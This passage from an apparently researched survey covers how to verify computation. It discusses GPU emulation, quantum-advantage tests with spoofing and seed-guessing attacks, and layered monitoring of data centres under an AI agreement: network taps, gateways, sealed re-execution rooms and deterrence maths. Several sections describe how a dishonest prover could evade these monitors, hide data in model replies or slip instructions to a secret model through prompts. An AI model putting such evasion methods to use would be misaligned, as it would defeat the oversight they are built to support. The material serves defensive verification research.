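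The emulator doesn't yet cover all the models and hardware a verifier would need to check. Cankaya built it for Nvidia GPUs and for models that use all their parameters for every token, but most of the largest models use only some for each token. On the H100 and related chips, Nvidia's software sometimes uses secret routines for texts shorter than about 250 tokens. Emulation also can't reproduce the unpredictable order of atomic additions, so the prover would have to avoid them.

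### Where the computation ran

A correct proof or a perfect match shows that somebody performed the computation, but not where. A prover could answer prompts on undeclared GPUs in another building, use the declared ones to train a hidden model, and still have entirely correct records.

Rounding differences can expose a false claim about the GPU's model, but they can't identify a particular chip or stop the prover from relaying a prompt to a real H100 elsewhere.

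The results can also reveal some kinds of hidden work. If a prover secretly adds another prompt to a batch, the batch size changes, and this often changes the last digits of the other replies. A verifier who recalculates those replies for the declared batch size would then find a mismatch. However, Cankaya found that some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and that batch size made no difference when a model was reading a text of more than about 4,000 tokens. Routines designed to give the same results for every batch size remove this signal. A separate job that runs before or after the declared one does not change the declared results either.

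Random sampling can't find work that the prover never recorded, because the verifier picks only from the records it has. In his inspection scheme, Cankaya therefore proposes devices on the data centre's network cables that capture the records independently of the prover. He also proposes wiping memory, among other defences against hidden work.

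## Tests that only a quantum computer should pass

In all the earlier tests, a dishonest prover's machine could do the same calculations as the claimed hardware, only more slowly or somewhere else. A quantum computer works in a fundamentally different way from an ordinary one, but an ordinary computer can imitate a small quantum computer perfectly. A verifier who rents a quantum computer over the internet therefore needs a task that is too hard for an ordinary computer to imitate.

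A quantum computer stores data in qubits. The state of *n* qubits assigns a number, called an amplitude, to each of the 2^*n* possible strings of *n* bits. The computer applies a series of gates, known as a circuit. Each gate acts on one or two qubits and combines amplitudes, so that some grow and others cancel out. Measuring the qubits then gives a single string, with probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude, and destroys the rest of the state. With 56 qubits there are about 7 × 10¹⁶ amplitudes, and an ordinary computer would need more than 500 petabytes just to store them.

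### Scoring a random circuit

In a random-circuit test, the verifier sends a circuit of randomly chosen gates, and the prover has to run it and return the measured string before a deadline. After many circuits, the verifier picks some of the answers and calculates a score, the linear cross-entropy:

score = 2^*n* × (average of *p*(*x*)) − 1.

Here *x* is the string the prover returned, and *p*(*x*) is the probability that a perfect quantum computer running the same circuit would return it.

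A prover that ignores the circuit and returns random strings scores about 0, because the average of *p*(*x*) over all strings is 1/2^*n*. A quantum computer returns strings with high *p*(*x*) more often. For a large random circuit, this doubles the average *p*(*x*) of the returned strings, so a perfect machine scores about 1. Errors lower the score, so a machine whose output is 30% ideal and 70% noise scores about 0.3.

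The verifier has to simulate the circuit to calculate *p*(*x*). Nobody knows a general shortcut, so checking one answer exactly takes about as much work as forging one perfectly. A forger who accepts a low score can do less work than the verifier. The verifier's only advantage is that it can spend days simulating the circuit, while the prover had to answer in seconds.

### The certified-randomness experiments

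In *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025) ran this test over the internet on H2-1, Quantinuum's 56-qubit quantum computer. They wanted random numbers from a machine they didn't have to trust. Quantum measurements can't be completely predictable, unlike the output of a program that simulates a circuit, so evidence that a quantum computer produced the answers is also evidence that nobody knew them beforehand.

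They sent 60,952 circuits in batches of 30 or 40, asked for one string per circuit, and discarded any batch that failed or took more than 2.5 seconds per circuit. This left 30,010 answers, which took 2.154 seconds each on average, just under the limit of 2.2. They checked 1,522 of these and got a score of 0.32, just above the pass mark of 0.3. Random strings would typically have scored within 0.03 of zero. The pass mark was so close to the machine's expected score that an honest run had only about an even chance of passing.

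Simulating one of the circuits exactly takes 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 100 seconds on the whole of Frontier, the world's fastest supercomputer at the time. Checking 1,522 answers therefore took the equivalent of 42 hours on Frontier, while the quantum computer produced all 30,010 answers in 18 hours.

A cheat can do part of the simulation and accept a proportionally lower score. If its computer performs *A* operations a second, the time limit is *t* and a full simulation takes *B* operations, it can score about

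*A* × *t*/*B*.

For Frontier and 2.2 seconds, this is 0.02, far below the pass mark. Faster exact simulation methods don't help the cheat much in the long run, because the verifier can use them too and choose harder circuits. Better approximate methods are more dangerous because they may help only the cheat.

Liu and colleagues assumed an adversary with four times Frontier's computing power and a perfect quantum computer that it used as little as possible. To have more than a one-in-a-million chance of passing, the adversary had to use the quantum computer for at least 1,297 of the 30,010 answers. Passing is thus good evidence that the prover has a quantum computer, but it guarantees only that at least about 4% of the answers came from one. Liu and colleagues extracted 71,273 random bits from the data.

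This guarantee also assumes that the adversary decides in advance which circuits to run on the quantum computer, runs each of them only once, and never makes a batch fail on purpose. The last assumption matters because about half the circuits ended up in discarded batches. The guarantee further assumes that the adversary has no better simulation methods than the verifier. Liu and colleagues mention that another group raised the scores of simulated answers to an earlier test about sevenfold by selecting the best of many rough ones, but they didn't measure how much this would help against their own circuits. By their calculations, an adversary with six times Frontier's power would reduce the guaranteed randomness to zero, so an adversary with a sevenfold gain could do the same using only Frontier's power.

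The verifier also generated all its circuits from a seed of only 32 bits. A cheat could try the 4.3 billion possible seeds until one reproduced the first few circuits. The cheat would then know the remaining circuits in advance, and which answers the verifier would check. A longer seed would prevent this.

The follow-up, *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states* (Liu, Niroula and colleagues, 2025), left much less time for cheating. The verifier sent each circuit one layer at a time to Helios, Quantinuum's 98-qubit machine, and held back the last layer, which determines how to measure the qubits. In the paper's numerical tests, a simulator could do little useful work without that layer. After receiving it, Helios took 30 milliseconds on average to answer. Late answers counted as zero rather than being discarded. With 64 qubits, the machine scored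 0.586 on 11,961 checked circuits.

Neither experiment identifies the machine that answered. A prover could forward the circuits to someone else's quantum computer, although an answer that arrives within 30 milliseconds must have come from less than 4,500 kilometres away.

### How far simulation has come

In 2019, Google reported that a 53-qubit machine had taken 200 seconds to do a random-circuit task that would take an ordinary supercomputer 10,000 years. The 10,000-year estimate assumed one particular algorithm. Qiu, Qing and colleagues recount in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (2026) how better methods cut the time to days, then hours, then minutes. Ordinary computers eventually produced better samples than Google's machine in less time.

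Larger random circuits have been harder to simulate. Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, writes that Google's 2019 experiment is still the only main random-circuit experiment that anyone has simulated. Simulating a 56-qubit experiment from 2021 is within reach, but known methods are nowhere near simulating the later ones, which use up to 98 qubits.

Nobody can calculate the scores of those later experiments directly either, so researchers estimate them from circuits that are easier to check. 凤凰网's *IBM量子处理器仅用19秒完成百万次采样，挑战超级计算机110年任务* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a recent example. The company BlueQubit used 61 qubits of an IBM machine to produce a million samples in 19 seconds, a task it estimated would take the Frontier supercomputer 110 years. To estimate the quality of the samples, its researchers cut the circuit into pieces small enough to simulate.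 They also ran circuits forwards and then backwards, which should return the qubits to their starting state. Both methods gave similar results, and about 0.23% of the ideal signal remained.

These estimates are reasonable if the people running the machine are honest. A dishonest prover could recognise the easy circuits, simulate them, and return random strings for the hard ones. Hangleiter argues that quantum computers have outperformed ordinary ones by the standards of experimental physics, but that a dishonest provider could still exploit gaps in the evidence. A verifier who distrusts the prover must use circuits it can simulate itself, as in the certified-randomness experiments.

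A prover can also aim for a high score without simulating the circuit accurately, which researchers call spoofing. The best-known fast methods cut the circuit into small pieces at carefully chosen places. The score falls by a constant factor with each layer of gates, so after *d* layers it is roughly e^(−κ*d*). Hangleiter puts κ between 0.4 and 0.5 for the best spoofing programs on the grid-shaped circuits used by Google and a Chinese group, and between 0.2 and 0.4 for the quantum machines. After 20 layers, a spoofing program with κ = 0.45 would score about 0.0001, and a quantum machine with κ = 0.3 would score about 0.0025. The quantum machines score higher, but nobody has proved that spoofing can't improve. *Sample-efficient benchmarking of shallow all-to-all random quantum circuits* (Bentsen, Fefferman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different, nonlinear score that separates noisy quantum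 computers from current spoofing programs on circuits with few layers.

### Circuits with built-in checks

In July 2026, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced computations that they said were beyond leading simulation methods but that they could still check for accuracy. The circuits consist mainly of Clifford gates, a restricted set that ordinary computers can simulate easily. The researchers use extra qubits to detect errors and discard any run in which they find one. To make the circuits hard to simulate, they either measure the qubits in an unusual way at the end or insert T gates, which are outside the restricted set, where they don't disturb the error checks.

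Other researchers soon simulated the announced circuit, and the team posted a modified one. In November, Qiu and colleagues used eight Nvidia H200 GPUs to produce samples for that circuit and for an earlier one without T gates:

| Circuit | Quantum score | Quantum time | GPU score | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 qubits, unusual final measurement | 0.466 | 1,950 s | 1.025 | 1,265 s |
| 64 qubits, 314 T gates | 0.390 | 870 s | 1.009 | 864 s |

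The checks made the second circuit easier to simulate. T gates can go only where an error of a certain kind would escape detection, and good checks leave few such places early in the circuit. Only one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 of 73 layers, and late T gates make simulation only slightly harder. Qiu and colleagues don't claim that every circuit with checks has this weakness. Their method doesn't directly apply to the certified-randomness circuits, which have general random gates in every layer.

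This scheme wouldn't suit a distrustful verifier even if nobody could simulate the circuit. As Hangleiter points out, samples that pass such checks are very easy to make up, so the verifier has to trust whoever runs the machine.

### Tests with a trapdoor

*A Cryptographic Test of Quantumness and Certifiable Randomness* (Brakerski, Christiano and colleagues, 2018) describes a test in which the verifier holds a secret, called the trapdoor, that lets it check answers quickly without simulating anything. The test uses a function *f* that gives the same output for two different inputs, a pair called a claw. Finding a claw should be impractical without the trapdoor.

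A simple example is *f*(*x*) = *x*² mod 77, for *x* from 0 to 38. Both 4 and 18 give 16. Anyone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can easily calculate both inputs from the output. Anyone who finds both inputs can also work out the factors, since 18 − 4 = 14 shares the factor 7 with 77. With a number hundreds of digits long, finding such a pair, called a claw, is as hard as factoring.

The test makes the prover commit to an output before it knows what the verifier will ask:

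1. The verifier creates *f* and its trapdoor, and sends only *f*.
2. The prover gives every possible input the same amplitude, computes *f* on all of them at once and measures the output *y*. Its qubits now hold equal amplitudes for the two inputs that give *y*, and zero for all others.
3. The prover sends *y*.
4. The verifier randomly asks for one of two things: an input that gives *y*, or an "equation", a nonzero string *d* that has an even number of ones in common with the XOR of the two inputs.
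5. The verifier uses the trapdoor to find both inputs, and checks the reply.

In the example, 4 and 18 are 000100 and 010010 in binary, and their XOR is 010110. The string 010100 passes because it shares two ones with the XOR, but 010000 fails because it shares only one.

A quantum computer can answer either question by choosing how to measure its qubits, but the measurement destroys the state, so it can't answer both. It never has to find a claw. An ordinary computer can pick an input and calculate *y* from it, so it always passes when the verifier asks for an input. When the verifier asks for an equation, the computer can guess and be right half the time, so it passes 75% of rounds.

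An ordinary program can't do much better because its memory can be saved and restored. If it could answer both questions reliably, someone could save its memory after it sent *y*, ask for an input, restore the memory and ask for an equation. They would then have both answers for the same *y*. Brakerski and colleagues prove that getting both answers is impractical for their function if a standard problem called learning with errors is hard. The problem is to recover a secret list of numbers from matrix products with small errors added, and no known quantum algorithm solves it efficiently. That proof doesn't cover the squaring function, so tests based on squaring replace the equation with an extra round of questions.

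### Demonstrations and the machines they need

Zhu, Kahanamoku-Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Proofs of Quantumness via Mid-Circuit Measurements*, ran both kinds of test on up to 11 qubits. Their machine held its qubits in a chain of charged atoms, and they moved part of the chain away to measure *y* without disturbing the rest. If *a* is the pass rate for inputs and *b* the pass rate for equations, an ordinary prover facing a hard enough function can't achieve much more than

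*a* + 2*b* = 2.

The machine clearly beat this limit in every version based on learning with errors. It also beat the corresponding limit for the squaring function in every case except the number 21, which needed the longest circuit.

An ordinary computer could have passed too, because it can find claws instantly in functions this small. The laboratory's own control system also acted as the verifier, using preprogrammed questions. The experiment showed that the steps work on real hardware, but it couldn't have exposed a dishonest prover. *Experimental Implementation of an Efficient Test of Quantumness* (2022), another 11-qubit experiment, replaced the verifier's question with a hash function, so the prover could complete the test without waiting for a question.

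A test that ordinary computers can't pass would need a much larger quantum computer. Zhu and colleagues estimate that it would take about 1,600 qubits. *Decentralized Consensus from Quantum Proof of Position* (2026) cites an estimate of about 1,000 qubits and 100,000 layers of gates. According to Hangleiter, today's machines have a few hundred qubits at most and can run thousands of gates before noise overwhelms the result.

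*Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) proposes a version with far fewer layers. The verifier sends either a function with claws or a similar-looking one without any, and the prover immediately returns both *y* and *d*. If the function has claws, the verifier checks the equation. Otherwise it checks only that *y* is a possible output. The prover can't tell which check the verifier will make, and it doesn't have to keep its qubits intact while waiting for a question.

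Researchers have also tried to hide a secret in circuits that current machines could run. The verifier would know, for example, that a certain pattern should appear in the answers. Hangleiter reports that others broke two such schemes by finding the secret in the circuit's description, and that no well-tested replacement exists.

Another test doesn't rely on unproven assumptions that certain problems are hard. *Quantum Computers Just Passed a Test That Classical Computers Fundamentally Can't* (Starr, 2026) describes a game in which someone secretly divides all strings of a given length into two equal groups. The player receives one string from the first group and has to name one from the second. With three-bit strings, an ordinary player wins at most 4 times in 7 on average, and with longer strings its chances approach one half. A quantum player receives a state that contains the whole first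 group, and could win every time if its machine made no errors. Quantinuum's H2 machines beat the ordinary limit with up to 55 qubits. But a verifier with only ordinary computers can't send a quantum state. If it sent instructions for preparing the state instead, the limit would no longer apply, because the player would know more than a single string.

### Checking a whole quantum computation

Passing a trapdoor test is evidence that the prover has a quantum computer, but not that it ran the customer's program correctly. In 2018, Urmila Mahadev showed how an ordinary computer could check that too. The prover prepares a state that encodes every step of the computation. The verifier could test this state by having each qubit measured in one of two ways, but it can't trust the prover to measure honestly, so the prover first uses trapdoor functions to commit to its qubits. The verifier tests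 these commitments in some rounds, and in the others it asks for the measurements and uses the trapdoors to decode the results.

The prover needs many more qubits than the original computation. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation with Quasilinear Resources, from Compiled Nonlocal Games* (2026) reduces this requirement, so that the qubits and communication needed grow almost in proportion to the size of the task. The multiplier still depends on how hard the trapdoor functions must be to break. Current machines can't run even the simpler trapdoor test at a secure size.

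## Combining the checks in a data centre

Suppose two rival states have agreed to limit AI development, and one wants evidence that the other's data centre ran only the work it declared. The prover owns the building and the chips, keeps the records, and can use its intelligence services to help it cheat. No single mechanism gives the verifier the evidence it needs for all four claims.

| Mechanism | The result is right | The work was done | This device did it | It did nothing else | Main gap |
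|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed puzzle | Only for the puzzle | Only for the puzzle | No | Only while the puzzle fills the chip | Work between puzzles |
| Residency test | No | No | Narrows down where the data is | Limits free memory | Hidden jobs that fit in the remaining memory |
| Proof of secure erasure | No | No | Only if the machine is disconnected | Deletes hidden jobs | Work after the wipe |
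| Software attestation | Only for the checksum | Only for the checksum | No | Only until the checked program ends | Faster chips or faster code |
| Device fingerprint | No | No | Yes, with trusted measuring software | No | A host that lies about the measurements |
| Attestation report with confidential computing | Evidence of which code ran | If the code keeps count | Yes, if the key is secret | If the log covers all the time | Stolen keys, or a maker under orders |
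| Timed reply | No | No | Gives a maximum distance | No | Helpers nearby |
| Re-execution or mathematical proof | Yes | Yes, by someone | No | No | Jobs missing from the records |
| Network tap | With re-execution | With re-execution | Identifies a group of machines | Exposes unexplained traffic | Hidden work whose results stay inside |
| Power sensor | No | Roughly | Yes, if nobody can move the sensor | Exposes large hidden jobs | Small hidden jobs |

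The claim that the chips did nothing else is the hardest to support, because re-execution can't reveal a job the prover never recorded and a wipe can't prevent one from starting afterwards. The verifier therefore needs an independent way to observe the machines as well as checks on the declared work.

### Recording the traffic and checking it later

Cankaya describes such a combination in his 2026 working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Nobody has built or tested the whole system, and he published the design partly to find out what is wrong with it. It works as follows:

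1. The two sides divide the GPUs into groups of perhaps a few hundred, called pods, and make sure that each pod can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables.
2. A tap on each cable hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The tap's circuits are fixed, so nobody can reprogram it.
3. The prover stores the traffic, along with a list of which hashes belong to which jobs.
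4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
5. The prover delivers the matching traffic to a sealed computer room inside the data centre, with the model and the other details needed for re-execution.
6. Three separate systems in the room check the traffic against the hashes and re-execute the job. The prover trusts one of them, the verifier another, and a third party the last.
7. The systems also check whether the job was allowed, for example whether it used an approved model for a permitted purpose.
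8. If all three agree, the room releases a short verdict to both sides.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips. A splitter made of fused glass fibre gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier's tap sends, so the prover can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap isn't leaking secrets. Re-execution inside the sealed room needs powerful GPUs, which may contain hidden flaws. A simpler trusted computer therefore gives the GPU the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed answer, so a compromised GPU can't just return that answer.

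The taps record what enters and leaves a pod, so a hidden job that stays inside one pod could go unrecorded. Cankaya therefore adds memory wipes and optional timed memory tests.

The pods suit models that answer prompts, because each copy of the model fits inside one pod. A large training run may use the whole cluster, so the monitored boundary would have to enclose the cluster, or the taps would have to handle the much faster cables between pods, probably by recording random samples.

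The design depends heavily on physical security. Cankaya assumes that guards, cameras or sensors continuously monitor the building's perimeter, the people inside, the taps' cables, and any suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers. Inspectors also examine random samples of the optical parts and seals, but they don't have to look inside the chips. Cankaya doesn't cover how to install everything securely. If the prover added a hidden cable during construction, the taps would record only part of the traffic.

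### A gateway at the edge of the building

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues), published by the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative in April 2026, proposes monitoring further out, at a gateway between the data centre and outside networks. The gateway hashes the traffic and removes places where the prover could hide messages. A sender can encode a message in packet fields that accept arbitrary numbers, or in the gaps between packets, so the gateway overwrites those fields with random numbers and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. To generate each random number, both sides commit to a number of their own, reveal it, and XOR the two, so neither side controls the result.

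The gateway makes the results of hidden work harder to get out of the building, but it doesn't directly stop the work. Exact re-execution would keep the prover from hiding data in a model's replies, but if the verifier tolerates small rounding differences, the prover can hide about 0.1 bits in each token. For 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

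The prover could also fake hardware failures and encode a message in the points where replies break off. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would carry about a kilobit a day if the prover faked no more failures than normally occur. That is enough to send a sentence or two of text, but far too little to send a model. The gateway also doesn't limit what comes in, so the prover could hide instructions to a secret model in ordinary-looking prompts.

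The researchers have simulated the gateway in software at about 39 megabits a second, but a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Other devices have cleaned traffic at that speed, so the remaining work is mostly to combine known parts and let experts attack the result.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence: security features built into AI chips, network taps, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Unlike the other two designs, their work also covers the possibility that the prover has a second data centre the verifier doesn't know about. A prover will choose the violation least likely to be caught, so perfect monitoring of one building could move the cheating to another. To prevent this, inspectors could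 track random samples of chips from the factory until their destruction.

The layers that rely on people need no new technology. They also protect the technical layers, because tampering with taps or chips requires staff, who might report it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. But a state could use a small, carefully vetted group, and AI is reducing the number of people needed.

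The technical layers are less independent than they look, because taps and power sensors both depend on physical security. A prover who corrupted the guards might defeat both at once.

### Deterring a prover who must not be caught

None of these systems would catch every hidden job. Cankaya argues that they don't have to, because a state that breaks an agreement in secret wants the other side to go on believing in it. He takes this idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who call such a party a covert adversary. It has no reason to cheat if

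*q* × *L* > *G*,

where *q* is the chance of detection, *L* is the loss if it is caught, and *G* is the expected gain.

In an invented example, a hidden training run is worth $5 billion to the prover, and detection would cost it $50 billion through sanctions and the collapse of the agreement. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 10%. Suppose the prover has to falsify one record in 10,000 to hide the run, and the verifier checks 1,000 random records a day. The chance of finding a false record in a single day is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5%, so a one-day violation would just be worth the risk. Over 30 days the chance rises to 95%, and the expected loss is $47.5 billion.

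The argument depends on how the prover itself values *L* and *G*. A state that expected a decisive military advantage might value the gain above any penalty, and then even certain detection wouldn't deter it. It might also need secrecy only until the model was finished.

Cankaya acknowledges that a state acting as the prover could also build a copy of the monitoring system, test its attack in private, and go ahead only if the attack worked reliably. He answers that a real attack would have to defeat every layer at the same time, on every attempt. Layering helps most if the verifier keeps some of its methods secret, since the prover can't rehearse against a layer it doesn't know about.

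### When an honest machine fails a check

Records can also fail a check when nobody has cheated. Cankaya and colleagues use figures from Meta's training of Llama 3 to estimate that 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. The agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every unexplained gap as a violation, but accepting every excuse would let the prover disguise cheating as hardware faults.

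Suppose, in the invented example, that faults also spoil one honest record in 10,000. The verifier then finds an average of three bad records a month at an honest data centre and six at a dishonest one. If a single bad record triggers an accusation, the verifier accuses an honest prover in 95% of months. If it waits for seven bad records in a month, it accuses an honest prover in about 3% of months but catches a dishonest one in only 39%. That detection rate is still enough for deterrence with these numbers, but an honest state would face a false accusation about once every two and a half years for each data centre.

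The prover has to keep its old records, so the verifier can go back and check ten times as many from the same month. The averages become 30 for honest provers and 60 for dishonest ones. With a threshold of 45, fewer than 1% of honest provers fail and about 2% of dishonest ones pass.

In Cankaya's design, a prover who can't produce the stored traffic fails outright, but a different result on re-execution or a disagreement between the three systems in the sealed room leads to an investigation. Repeating the re-execution can rule out a temporary fault in the room, but nobody can repeat the original run under its original conditions. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found at most about 30 memory errors per billion hours of operation, so incorrect software versions and careless record-keeping would probably cause more problems than faulty memory.

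Missing traffic can also have an innocent cause, such as drive failure. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year of outgoing traffic from 100,000 GPUs would fill about 45,000 large hard drives. If 1% of those drives fail each year, the prover loses 450, so it needs at least one spare copy of everything.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier respond in stages to an ambiguous finding. It could ask for an explanation, then investigate the particular machines or staff more closely, then ask for more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, it could demand that the prover switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on a procedure that always ends in a finding of either a fault or bad intent. He doesn't say what that procedure would be. It may be harder to design than the taps, because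 a state accused of cheating has an incentive to blame a software bug, and the proof may be in code it refuses to show.

### What the checks demand of the data centre

Cankaya wants the monitoring system to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that disks to store a year of traffic would cost €22.5 million, a fraction of 1% of the cost of a data centre with 100,000 GPUs.

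Memory tests are a much heavier burden. A residency test ties up memory that a busy chip needs, and a wipe interrupts the work. Amodo Design estimates that wiping the memory of a GB200 tray takes 43 minutes, so doing it once a week would take 0.4% of the tray's time. Wiping the disks as well could take more than 14%.

Re-execution uses little energy if the sample is small. Repeating one job in a thousand adds about 0.1% to energy use, or around 1% if emulation makes each repeat use ten times the energy. Speed puzzles use a chip's full power for as long as they run, so they make little sense as a permanent check.

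Confidentiality may be the hardest requirement to meet. Even a hash can reveal the text it covers if that text is too short. A model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, so a verifier could hash every possible one-token message and look up the matches. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many packets together.

The sealed room is a greater risk, because it exposes the prover's model weights and customers' data to a computer the verifier built. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter there. The verifier's computer could send one bit by causing a fault on purpose, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

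Guards are a continuing expense. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, and a large site needs many posts. The prover also has to let a rival's inspectors into one of its most sensitive buildings, year after year.

### Simpler ways to check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. If an agreement requires some chips to be idle, inspectors can count them, disconnect the power and seal the racks. Ten thousand H100s running at their rated 700 watts draw 7 megawatts, which is hard to hide from anyone metering the supply. A running chip is also a much clearer violation than a re-execution that doesn't match. The inspectors learn nothing about the prover's models, but nobody can use the chips.

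If the chips may run only one approved model, technicians from both states could set up the servers jointly and seal the cases. The verifier would then only have to check the seals. This would work best for a model whose weights are already public, because the other side's technicians might otherwise copy them. Joint setup wouldn't remove a backdoor already in the chips.

Scher and Thiergart also propose slowing the connections between groups of chips, which wouldn't require the verifier to see any code. A group of 128 GPUs could have fast internal links but a slow external one, fast enough for prompts and replies but too slow to share a training run with other groups. At 2,000 tokens a second per GPU and three bytes per token, the group's replies need less than a megabyte a second. At a megabyte a second, sending one full set of updates for a 70-billion-parameter model, about 140 gigabytes,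 would take 39 hours.

But training methods that communicate less are improving quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites companies that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. A limit that works now might have to become stricter every year, and eventually it would interfere with permitted work.

### Building the monitor into the chip

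A monitor built into the hardware, such as Petrie's proposed chip under the HBM, could observe the data itself, whereas taps and power sensors observe a chip from outside, so the verifier has to infer what it did. Designers could also build in a control that slows a chip down unless it regularly receives a signed licence. Ansari describes a design that would spread 10,000 small security circuits across an H100. They would take up less than 1% of the chip, and an attacker would have to disable all of them.

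These monitors raise the same question of trust as the vendor's signing keys, since one state's companies would probably design them. They also share a chip with hardware that manufacturers design for speed, and nobody can repair a flaw in the circuits after the chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A licensing system is politically difficult because whoever issues the licences could shut down another country's AI industry.

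Even with agreement on all of this, the chips would take years to arrive. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years until enough are in use. If work began now, enough would be in use between 2032 and 2034. Inspectors could, however, start counting and sealing existing chips as soon as a state let them in.
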